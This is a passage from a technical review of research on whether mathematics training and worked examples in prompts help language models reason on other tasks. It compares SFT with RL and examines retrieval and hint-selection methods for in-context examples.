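Huan and colleagues then got better evidence from a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct answers. They trained one SFT copy on solutions written in "thinking" mode, which contain long reasoning with second thoughts and checks, and another on shorter solutions written without that mode. They trained the RL copy with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each problem.

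| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.

RL did best in all three groups of tasks. Among the other reasoning tasks, the contrast is clearest on LiveCodeBench, where RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 percent and both kinds of SFT lowered it, to 21.9 and 23.5 percent. On non-reasoning tasks, SFT with thinking cut the average score by more than half.

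Some of that loss may come from unusable answers rather than lost knowledge. HaluEval questions call for a yes or a no, so guessing should score about 50 percent, yet the two SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3, probably because they failed to give answers that the software could recognize. One of the published examples shows how this can happen. The prompt asks the model to repeat the request and then write a resignation email. The RL model writes the email, but the SFT model produces more than 3,000 tokens of circular reasoning about what the instructions mean and never writes it.

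### An index of 741.5

The Transferability Index can be misleading when a base score or the mathematics gain is small. The SFT model without thinking gained only 4.6 points in mathematics, and its scores fell on two of the four other reasoning benchmarks, but its index for other reasoning is +741.5.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 16.0 | +23.1 |
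| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 13.0 | +39.8 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | +27.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 22.7 | −18.6 |
| **Mathematics average** | | | **+18.01** |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 48.7 | +14.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 23.5 | −20.9 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 69.3 | +547.7 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 35.0 | −6.9 |
| **Other reasoning average** | | | **+133.55** |

The index is 741.5 (133.55 divided by 18.01, times 100), and almost all of it comes from ACPBench. Without that benchmark, the index would be about −25.

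The low starting score on ACPBench, 10.7 percent, is doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 54.3 percent for the same base model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. With that baseline and the same trained score of 69.3, the index would be about 20. The most likely reason for the gap is again the form of the answers, since random guessing would score higher than 10.7 percent on four-option multiple-choice questions.

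The same formula gives SFT with thinking an index of 85.7 and RL an index of 83.9, so RL ranks last of the three (the paper prints 68.6 and 79.6, which do not follow from its own scores). Without ACPBench, RL ranks first at about 15, SFT with thinking is at about zero, and SFT without thinking is last. The raw scores therefore support the conclusion in favor of RL better than the index does.

The index also exaggerates losses when the mathematics gain is small. On non-reasoning tasks, the average relative loss was 65 percent for SFT with thinking and 45 percent for SFT without it, but the indices are −41 and −250. The second model's index is about six times worse only because the model learned less mathematics. The relative gain is undefined when the base model scores zero on a benchmark, as Llama 3.1 8B did on both years of AIME.

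### How much each model changed

Huan and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to how little it disturbs the model. Before and after training, they recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as it processes a text. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these numbers vary most. They then averaged the positions along the first two directions to get a center for the model before training and another for the model after it, and used the distance between the centers to measure how far the model had drifted.

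On mathematics, the drift was 8.5 for RL, 19.2 for SFT with thinking and 21.4 for SFT without it. The models' predictions also shifted less with RL. KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT without thinking on MATH-500, and 0.019 and 0.283 on IFEval.

However, drift in the hidden states doesn't fully account for the scores. Drift on non-reasoning tasks was almost the same for RL (36.9) and SFT with thinking (38.2), yet the RL model gained 7.5 points on average and the SFT model lost 24.5. The size of the change in the parameters explains even less. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the same trained models with the base model and found that each kind of training had changed about 98 percent of the parameters, by similar total amounts.

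Bai and colleagues also wrote separate tests for five skills: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. RL kept the five skills fairly even. SFT improved some and pushed others below the base model's level, even in mathematics, where the 14-billion-parameter model got worse at calculation, simulation and especially recall. They conclude that the training objective causes the difference. But the SFT and RL copies also trained on different texts, because a larger model generated the SFT solutions and the RL model generated its own.

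### Longer training and better solutions

Later experiments changed the training texts and the amount of training, and SFT transferred much better. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects dipped early and later rose above the base model's. The answers grew much longer during the dip and then shorter again, which suggests that the model copied the length of the reasoning before learning to use that reasoning.

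Repeating solutions helped more than adding new ones. With 640 training steps in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 percent for one pass through 20,000. Huan and colleagues had stopped their SFT after one and a half passes.

Ren and colleagues also kept the problems the same and changed the solutions:

| Solutions used to train Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
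|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning from Qwen3-32B | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final write-up | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written, often with missing steps | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

All three models were trained with SFT on the same problems, yet their LiveCodeBench scores range from 17 points below the base model to almost 18 above it. This range is about twice as wide as the gap between SFT and RL on that benchmark in the earlier comparison, and it weakens any general claim about what SFT does. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that poor transfer may come from unfavorable training conditions.

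The base model also mattered. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the same long solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across subjects, the 8- and 4-billion ones improved less, and the 1.7-billion one barely improved or got worse on every benchmark. The smaller models also kept writing very long answers. SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same base model, problems and number of updates. However, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to how the reward is set up.

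Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether SFT generalizes less well than RL simply because it gets too little data. RL trains on eight attempts at each problem, while SFT usually trains on one solution. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RL raised its average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but not on the general tasks. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the general tasks. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, it matched RL. SFT on a mixture of 90 percent solutions from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

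This makes the amount of data a serious alternative explanation for the gap between SFT and RL. It doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, since most of the best SFT data came from a model already trained with RL. Answer format is a problem here too. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1 percent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, down from 9.2 percent before training.

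### The same training, two base models

The strongest evidence that the base model matters comes from Cheng and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same GRPO training on 48,000 of the mathematics problems from the earlier controlled comparison. Both models improved on MATH-500 and both years of AIME. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse.

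| Benchmark | Qwen, before → after RL | Gemma, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
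| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Both models were trained and tested on the same problems, so no measure of task similarity alone could predict these opposite results. However, the models differ in more than family, since Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not. This may be why Gemma started so much higher on several of these tests.

RL also did more damage than in the earlier study. Qwen's score fell by 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on HaluEval, while the RL model of Huan and colleagues gained 0.8 and 5.0. Their model also reached 55.7 percent on AIME 2024, against 33.1 here, although both runs used the same base model and a similar recipe. Because two runs of nominally the same training can differ this much, any single comparison of SFT and RL calls for caution.

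SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. It lowered Qwen's scores on ten of them and raised them on four, including GPQA-Diamond (from 42.4 to 56.1). Cheng and colleagues suggest that solutions by another Qwen model suited Qwen better than Gemma. In mathematics, SFT improved Qwen's performance far more than RL did, raising its score on AIME 2024 to 63.0 percent.

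### Fewer methods per question

To see what RL had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions before and after its mathematics training. A language model described the solution method in each response and then grouped the responses to each question by method, without being told which model had written them. A second model checked the work. Two responses counted as using the same method if they differed only in notation, errors or completeness.

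The average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. For example, one programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a given distance apart. Before RL, eight responses searched a sorted list, six compared every pair and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 searched a sorted list.

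Of the 3,840 responses after RL, 487 (12.7 percent) used a route that was absent from the 16 base responses to the same question. Some of these routes may not be new, because a sample of 16 can easily miss a route that the base model uses. A route it uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first, and measuring how often this happens would show how much of the 12.7 percent is due to chance.

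### One success in 1,024 attempts

Sampling far more responses gives a better idea of which problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and Pass@N is the average of this chance over a benchmark. Earlier studies disagreed about how RL affects Pass@N. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@N for large N, while *ProRL*, also from 2025, reported that long RL training raised both.

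Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. Each cell gives the score before and after RL on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
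| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Many of the changes in Pass@1024 are too small to interpret. Each AIME has 30 problems, and Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two combinatorics problems. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved one of them three times and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which has a single correct response. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that guesses will almost certainly get every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The gains on BoxNet, a puzzle benchmark that the base models rarely solve, are much larger and appear for both models.

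The clearest loss occurred in another Qwen run, when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics. One CodeContests problem is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. The trained model never solved it, and every program it wrote was too slow. In the same run, Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent. So training can improve a model's average performance while removing a method that one problem needs.

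### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. The chance of solving a problem is the sum, over all strategies that work for it, of

(chance of choosing the strategy) × (chance of carrying it out correctly).

Each strategy has a score on each problem, and the model is more likely to choose a strategy with a higher score. The score depends on adjustable parameters and on a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes the problem. Training on a source problem shifts the parameters in the direction of that problem's features, so the scores on a target problem also shift, by an amount that depends on the overlap *c* between the two problems' features. The target scores shift as much as the source scores when *c* is 1 and don't shift when *c*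 is 0.

Turning scores into probabilities gives the transfer formula. Let *p*(*z*) and *p*′(*z*) be the probabilities of choosing strategy *z* on the source before and after training, and *q*(*z*) and *q*′(*z*) the same probabilities on the target. Then

*q*′(*z*) ∝ *q*(*z*) × [*p*′(*z*) / *p*(*z*)]ᶜ,

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. With several source problems, each one contributes a factor of the same kind.

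Suppose there are two strategies, A and B. On the source task, training moves A from 0.3 to 0.9 and B from 0.7 to 0.1. The target task starts at 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the overlap is 0.5, so the formula takes the square root of each ratio.

| | Ratio on the source | Square root | Target before | Product | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 1.732 | 0.2 | 0.346 | 0.53 |
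| **B** | 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143 | 0.378 | 0.8 | 0.302 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.649, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. If only A works on the target and the model always carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 20 to 53 percent. If only B works, the rate falls from 80 to 47 percent, even though the training and the overlap are the same. A larger overlap would make the gain or the loss bigger, so similarity between two problems helps only if training favors a strategy that works on the target.

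The formula also shows how Pass@N can rise without any new strategy. If the only strategy that works has a probability of 0.0005, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 40 percent. Raising the probability to 0.005 lifts that chance to 99 percent, though Pass@1 is still only 0.5 percent.

### What RL keeps and SFT drops

With enough training, the model of Cheng and colleagues predicts that RL leaves only the strategies that work most widely on the source problems, weighted by overlap. The strategies that remain keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. This is how the same training can help one base model and hurt another, as in an invented case with four strategies:

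| Strategy | Works on the source | Works on the target | First model, before | Second model, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | no | no | 0.4 | 0.1 |

RL removes C and D from both models. The first model could solve the target with A or C, so its success rate started at 50 percent. Only A still solves the target, and the model now chooses it with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), so its success rate rises to 80 percent. The second model started at 70 percent, mostly because of C, and drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33 percent.

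SFT keeps only the strategies that the solutions demonstrate most, again weighted by overlap. If the teacher always uses B, neither model can solve the target, even though A would also have worked on the source problems. If the teacher always uses A, both models solve the target every time and do better than with RL. The theory therefore predicts that the result depends more on the teacher, not that SFT always transfers worse. This fits the wide range that Ren and colleagues found when they changed the solutions.

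These results rest on strong assumptions. The list of strategies is fixed, and the base model gives each one at least a small probability, so training can never produce a new one. The features don't change during training, whereas real training alters nearly every parameter. The features of different training problems must also be independent, and the model must be able to learn every training answer. To turn strategy choices into success rates, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the target. This assumption excludes gains from better arithmetic or more careful checking, which are obvious ways mathematics training could help elsewhere.

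The RL result also requires a small penalty for moving away from the base model. Without it, the theory predicts that RL keeps only the most probable of the strategies that work. Huan and colleagues switched this penalty off in their RL run, so the theory doesn't directly explain why their RL model kept its other abilities. Nobody has measured the overlaps between actual training and test problems either. The formula can explain a gain or loss after the fact, but it hasn't yet predicted one.

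### How far this restates the shared-method view

The formula already includes much of the shared-method view. Training helps on the target when it favors a strategy that works there. The overlap between the strategies that training favors and those that work on the target is itself a measure of similarity, though it depends on how the model represents the problems. The formula adds the base model's starting preferences and separates the methods a training procedure rewards from those it only could have shown.

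This view also fits a result from Goudarzi and colleagues that the shared-method view does not explain. Of the five models, only Qwen3-4B got worse on average after training on problems with the same topic but a different method. It was also the only one that could solve many of the problems before training, so it had good strategies that it could lose.

The stronger claim, that similarity between tasks matters much less than the training method and the base model, has little support. The studies comparing SFT with RL all trained on broad collections of mathematics problems, and none varied whether the source and target tasks shared a method. Goudarzi and colleagues did vary this, and transfer was better with a shared method for all five base models, though the size of the advantage differed between models. They used only SFT, so it is still unknown whether RL would give the same result.

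Shared methods may even explain part of the difference between SFT and RL. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in their training solutions and found 138. When they increased the number of solutions per problem from one to eight, the training set covered more of the rare methods. The trained models then used those methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. This suggests that RL transfers well partly because it exposes a model to more ways of solving each problem. But the larger sets also contained more text of every kind, so the rare methods may not have caused the improvement.

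Other effects have little to do with solution methods. In one ToolUse example from Cheng and colleagues, the task is to request five facts about axolotls through a software tool. The base model makes one correct call and stops. After RL on mathematics, Qwen makes the same correct call but fails the test because it doesn't stop there. It invents the next part of the conversation and calls the tool again.

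## Whether a shared method helps when examples are only in the prompt

Training changes a model's habits along with its methods, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the content of the examples. Prompting avoids part of this problem because the parameters stay fixed. Unlike training, it also lets researchers choose different worked examples for each test question. If the shared-method view holds for prompting too, examples that use the right method should help more than examples that merely look like the question.

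### Choosing examples by question or by solution

The usual way to choose examples is to compare questions. The software compares the embedding of the new question, a list of numbers *q*, with the embedding *x* of each question in a collection of solved problems by computing the cosine similarity,

*s*(*q*, *x*) = (*q* · *x*) / (|*q*| |*x*|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The problems with the highest scores go into the prompt, together with their solutions.

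This procedure favors surface similarity. Given the committees problem, it would probably pick the quarrels problem before the one about the solid. Choosing by solution structure is harder because the model hasn't solved the new question yet, so the retriever, the program that picks the examples, must predict the method from the question alone.

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well retrievers rank math problems by their relevance to a given problem. It drew 1,000 queries from a set of 283,000 mostly high-school problems and gave each query 150 candidates. A language model ranked the candidates by comparing them in pairs, and each retriever was tested on how well it reproduced that ranking. Embedding models trained for reasoning did best, but all retrievers performed poorly on algebra and calculus, where much of a problem consists of symbols. Candidates can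 rank highly for sharing concepts as well as methods, so a good score doesn't prove that a retriever recognizes methods.

### Matching the arithmetic

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Analogy*, trained a retriever to recognize one simple kind of structure. The computational graph of a word problem is the set of operations that leads from its numbers to the answer. These two problems have the same graph, *a* × *b* ÷ *c*:

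- A slow printer makes 30 pages a minute and needs 6 minutes for a job that a fast printer finishes in 4. How many pages a minute does the fast printer make? (30 × 6 ÷ 4 = 45)
- Campers fill 12 tents with 5 people in each. How many tents would they need with 6 people in each? (12 × 5 ÷ 6 = 10)

The training data came from Math23k, a collection of Chinese word problems that gives an equation for each answer. Yang and colleagues used about 5,000 of them and paired each problem with another that had the same graph. Training then adjusted the embeddings to bring the partners together and push other problems away. For one question, the quantity to minimize is

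−log [ exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/*τ*)) ],

where *s*⁺ is its similarity to its partner, *s*⁻ is its similarity to each of the 30 other problems in the same batch, and *τ* is 0.05. Suppose the partner scores 0.8 and only one other problem comes close, at 0.7. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Pushing the other problem down to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.02. The retriever reads only the questions, so it has to learn which wordings go with which graphs.

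Yang and colleagues put eight retrieved examples before each test question and compared three ways of choosing them. They used six collections of word problems, three with single-equation solutions and three, including GSM8K, with solutions written out in words. The last two columns of the table show the gain from graph matching over question matching for each type of solution.

| Size of the answering model | Random examples | Similar questions | Similar graphs | Gain, equations | Gain, written solutions |
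|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.6 | 27.6 | 34.3 | +12.3 | +0.9 |
| 1–1.5 billion | 27.6 | 40.7 | 47.1 | +9.2 | +3.6 |
| 3 billion | 52.7 | 57.6 | 60.8 | +6.3 | +0.1 |
| 7–8 billion | 59.7 | 66.2 | 68.8 | +4.2 | +0.9 |
| 70–72 billion | 66.3 | 72.8 | 74.4 | +2.8 | +0.3 |

Most of the benefit appears where the solutions are equations. There, an example with the right graph works as a template, and the model only has to insert the new numbers, which is a very narrow form of transfer. On GSM8K, which has written solutions, graph matching did slightly worse than question matching for the 8-billion-parameter model (79.2 percent versus 80.4 percent). This difference between equations and written solutions may have other causes. The retriever was trained on equations, and many problems in MathQA, which also has written solutions, differ only in their numbers, so similar questions already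 have the same graph. Larger models also gained less, perhaps because they could solve more of the problems without an example to follow.

Even so, the graphs themselves seem to matter. On Math23k, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.7 percent when given examples with similar questions, 66.6 percent with examples from the trained retriever, and 68.2 percent when Yang and colleagues chose examples by the true graphs. In one case they describe, the query was about the price of two series of books. The ordinary retriever returned only problems about books, which needed different arithmetic, while the trained one found problems on other subjects with similar graphs.

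### Matching named skills

Competition problems rarely reduce to a formula, so matching them by method requires a looser description of the method. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 named the skill needed for each training problem in MATH, then merged the resulting list of about 5,000 different names into 117 broader skills. At test time, the model picked the skill that a new question seemed to need and received eight random examples with that label.

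GPT-4 scored 53.9 percent on MATH with examples matched by skill, 50.3 percent with examples from the same subject, such as geometry or algebra, and 42.2 percent with the standard fixed examples. Skill matching beat subject matching in all seven subjects, and with 5,000 test problems the 3.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, scored 2.3 points higher with skill matching than with subject matching, using GPT-4's skill labels.

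However, many of the skills are narrower topics. The label "understanding of triangles", for example, covers problems with quite different solutions. The experiment shows that closer matching helps, but not whether this is because the examples share a topic or a method. A further test makes it less likely that the model just copied the layout of the examples. Didolkar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer 500 MATH problems with short programs. With four fixed examples written as programs, it scored 52.0 percent. Replacing three of them with skill-matched solutions in ordinary prose raised the score to 59.3 percent, even though the answer still had to be a program.

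Transfer to other benchmarks was small. Skill-matched examples from GSM8K raised GPT-4's score on SVAMP from 91.9 to 92.6 percent, a gain of seven problems in 1,000. GPT-4 already scored so high that a larger effect would have been hard to see.

Guo and colleagues found no benefit from a shared arithmetic operation in their fine-tuning experiment, but they got a different result with prompts. They gave the models eight examples that shared either the operation or the format of the test question, and compared each set with eight random examples. Sharing the operation raised Code Llama's accuracy by 0.8 points, while sharing the format lowered it by 7.1. For Llemma, the changes were +2.2 and −2.6. Most of the difference between the two sets thus comes from the format-matched examples lowering accuracy. Operation-matched examples did not have the same advantage with Mistral.

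In another test, with 93 skills from Khan Academy exercises, examples of the target skill helped more than examples of related skills. Guo and colleagues concluded that models can tell skills apart in a prompt but not through fine-tuning. However, Goudarzi and colleagues later found that a shared method helped when they fine-tuned models on full solutions.

None of these prompting experiments varies topic and method independently the way that later study did. An experimenter could do this by putting solutions from the same-approach or same-topic source in the prompt instead of training on them.

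### Similar questions that need different procedures

Longer prompts can hold many more examples, but using similar questions in them sometimes does harm. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 128 examples per prompt. Three were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5), and two were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), which write out long deliberations before they answer. For each test question, they ranked the training questions by cosine similarity and built one prompt from the most similar and another from the least similar. They compared both with a set of examples chosen without regard to similarity.

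On BANKING77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, models did better with the most similar examples than with the least similar ones. On two reasoning tasks, the geometry and number theory problems in MATH and the questions about detective novels in DetectiveQA, they did worse with the most similar examples than with the least similar or unselected ones. This was true of both the ordinary and the reasoning models. Chung and colleagues plot these averages as curves but don't state the size of the gaps.

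Their explanation fits the shared-method view. Messages that look alike usually belong in the same category, but mathematics problems that look alike may need different procedures. In one of their examples, a right triangle has shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees, and the task is to find the longer of the two pieces it divides that side into. The smaller triangle containing this piece has the same angles as the large one, so the piece is to 80 as 80 is to 100, which gives 64. The retriever found another problem about lengths in right triangles, but one in which every triangle has a 60-degree angle. Its solution halves a length twice, from 24 to 12 to 6, which doesn't help answer the question.

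That is only one example, and Chung and colleagues did not label the methods across the whole set or test examples chosen for a shared method. The least similar geometry examples were still geometry problems, so the result doesn't show that unrelated examples would work better. The order of the examples may also have affected the result, since the most similar example came first in its prompt, farthest from the question. Order matters considerably in these tasks: reordering the same 64 geometry examples to move more gradually from one kind of problem to the next raised Qwen3-14B's score from 65.1 to 68.9 percent and GPT-5.2's from 75.4 to 80.8 percent.

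Chung and colleagues also tested whether models use the procedures in their examples at all. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced every solution with a copy of the first one, so almost every question had the wrong solution.

| Score on geometry (%) | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correct solutions | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, one solution repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 |
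| Qwen3-14B, correct solutions | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, one solution repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 |

They take the lower scores at 128 examples as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. But the differences amount to about 6 and 12 problems out of 479. Scores in the rows with a repeated solution also improve as the prompt grows. Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points from the extra examples when the solutions were correct and 8.1 points when nearly all were wrong. Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.6 points. So at least half of each model's improvement did not depend on a relevant solution.

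Results also depended on who wrote the solutions. With 16 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6 percent when the solutions came from the dataset and 35.6 percent when they were its own attempts, even though Chung and colleagues had deliberately chosen attempts with wrong answers. They suggest that a model learns more from reasoning it can easily follow. The advantage fell to about 3 points with 90 examples and was smaller for stronger models.

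### Solutions that also work on other problems

A model's own solutions are convenient examples, but they can reach the correct answer by an unsound method. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tried to filter out such solutions. They had a model solve the training problems in GSM8K and write each solution both in words and as a short program. If the answer was right, they looked for three other training problems with the same logical structure. A language model then changed only the numbers in the program to fit each of these problems. They kept the original solution as an example if enough of the adapted programs gave correct answers.

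For the baker's problem, the program would multiply Friday's rolls by 2, divide by 6 and multiply by 4. A similar problem might have three times as many loaves on the second day, 5 loaves to a bag and a price of 7 dollars. The same steps should work with the new numbers. A program that got 60 dollars by coincidence, such as by adding 45 and 15, would fail on the similar problem.

The distilled collection kept a little over half of the training problems. For each test question, Ye and colleagues retrieved the eight examples from this collection with the most similar wording. They tested the models on GSM8K, SVAMP and three versions of GSM-Symbolic: the basic version, P1, which adds one clause to each problem, and P2, which adds two. The table compares the distilled examples with two collections filtered only for correct answers, one with solutions in words and the other with programs added.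 The collection with programs is the closer comparison because the distilled examples also contain programs.

| Score (%) | Llama 3 8B: words only | With programs | Distilled | Qwen2.5-7B: words only | With programs | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 91.7 |
| SVAMP | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 76.9 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
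| P1 | 63.7 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| P2 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

Distillation gave the best score in every row. Ye and colleagues stress that its advantage grows as the test problems differ more from GSM8K. For Qwen, the gain over examples in words rises from 0.2 points on GSM8K to 1.6 on SVAMP and 7.2 on P2. The closer comparison does not show this pattern, since Qwen gains 6.8 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on P2. Llama gained only about 0.8 points on P2 in either comparison. Two reasoning models also gained more on GSM8K than on P2. The filter seems to produce better examples in general, with no consistent extra benefit for unfamiliar problems.

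A stricter filter did not help either. When Ye and colleagues checked each solution against five similar problems instead of three, the collection shrank by more than 40 percent, and Qwen's score on SVAMP fell from 95.5 to 89.7, below its score without distillation. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety, since a correct program can fail on less similar problems because of small differences and then be filtered out. Checking that a method works on similar problems therefore doesn't help if the remaining collection has no method that suits the new question.

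### Strategies that a model cannot carry out

Even the right method may not help a model that can't use it. Advising a student to count the agreements between pairs of judges gives away most of the singers problem, but the student still has to do the counting and compare the totals. The vaguer advice to "count something in two ways" is also correct and relevant, but it leaves the student with almost all of the work.

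Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish how often a strategy appears in correct solutions from how well it works as a hint, which they call executability. They used 4,895 challenging problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. A language model extracted three to five strategies from each solution, and Liang and colleagues sorted these into 30 types, such as invariants, case analysis and setting up coordinates.

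To measure executability, they gave a model one strategy as a hint, let it attempt the problem several times and checked only the final answers. If *y* of *T* attempts succeed, the estimated chance of success is

(1 + *y*) / (2 + *T*).

With three attempts, two successes give a score of 3/5, or 0.6, and three give 4/5, or 0.8. The added constants keep a few lucky attempts from producing a score of 1.

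The strategies people use most were not always the best hints. Human solutions relied more on symmetry, invariants and extra lines in a diagram, and model solutions more on coordinates and algebra. Case analysis and coordinates often worked better as hints when they came from a model's solution. Similar triangles and prime factorization worked better when they came from a person's solution, although models seldom used these strategies on their own.

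The measure records success with the hint, not the improvement over having no hint, so a strategy drawn from easy problems can score well even if the model doesn't use it. A low score also doesn't show that the model tried the strategy and failed. In a check on 100 problems, GPT-5.1 judged that correct solutions were much more likely than incorrect ones to apply at least one suggested strategy properly. This supports executability, but the same pattern would appear if the correct solutions came from easier problems.

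Using the scores to choose hints gives better evidence. Liang and colleagues' system collects strategies from human and model solutions. For each problem, it searches for suitable types of strategy, strategies that have worked on similar problems and, as a fallback, strategies with a related meaning. A small predictor trained on the results of earlier attempts then selects up to five strategies. The table shows average scores over five runs on the 2025 AIME.

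| Hints | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Strategies chosen by shared words | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| Strategies chosen by meaning | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Chosen by meaning, with more variety | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| From model solutions only | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| From human solutions only | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| From both, chosen by executability | 74.0 | 74.7 |

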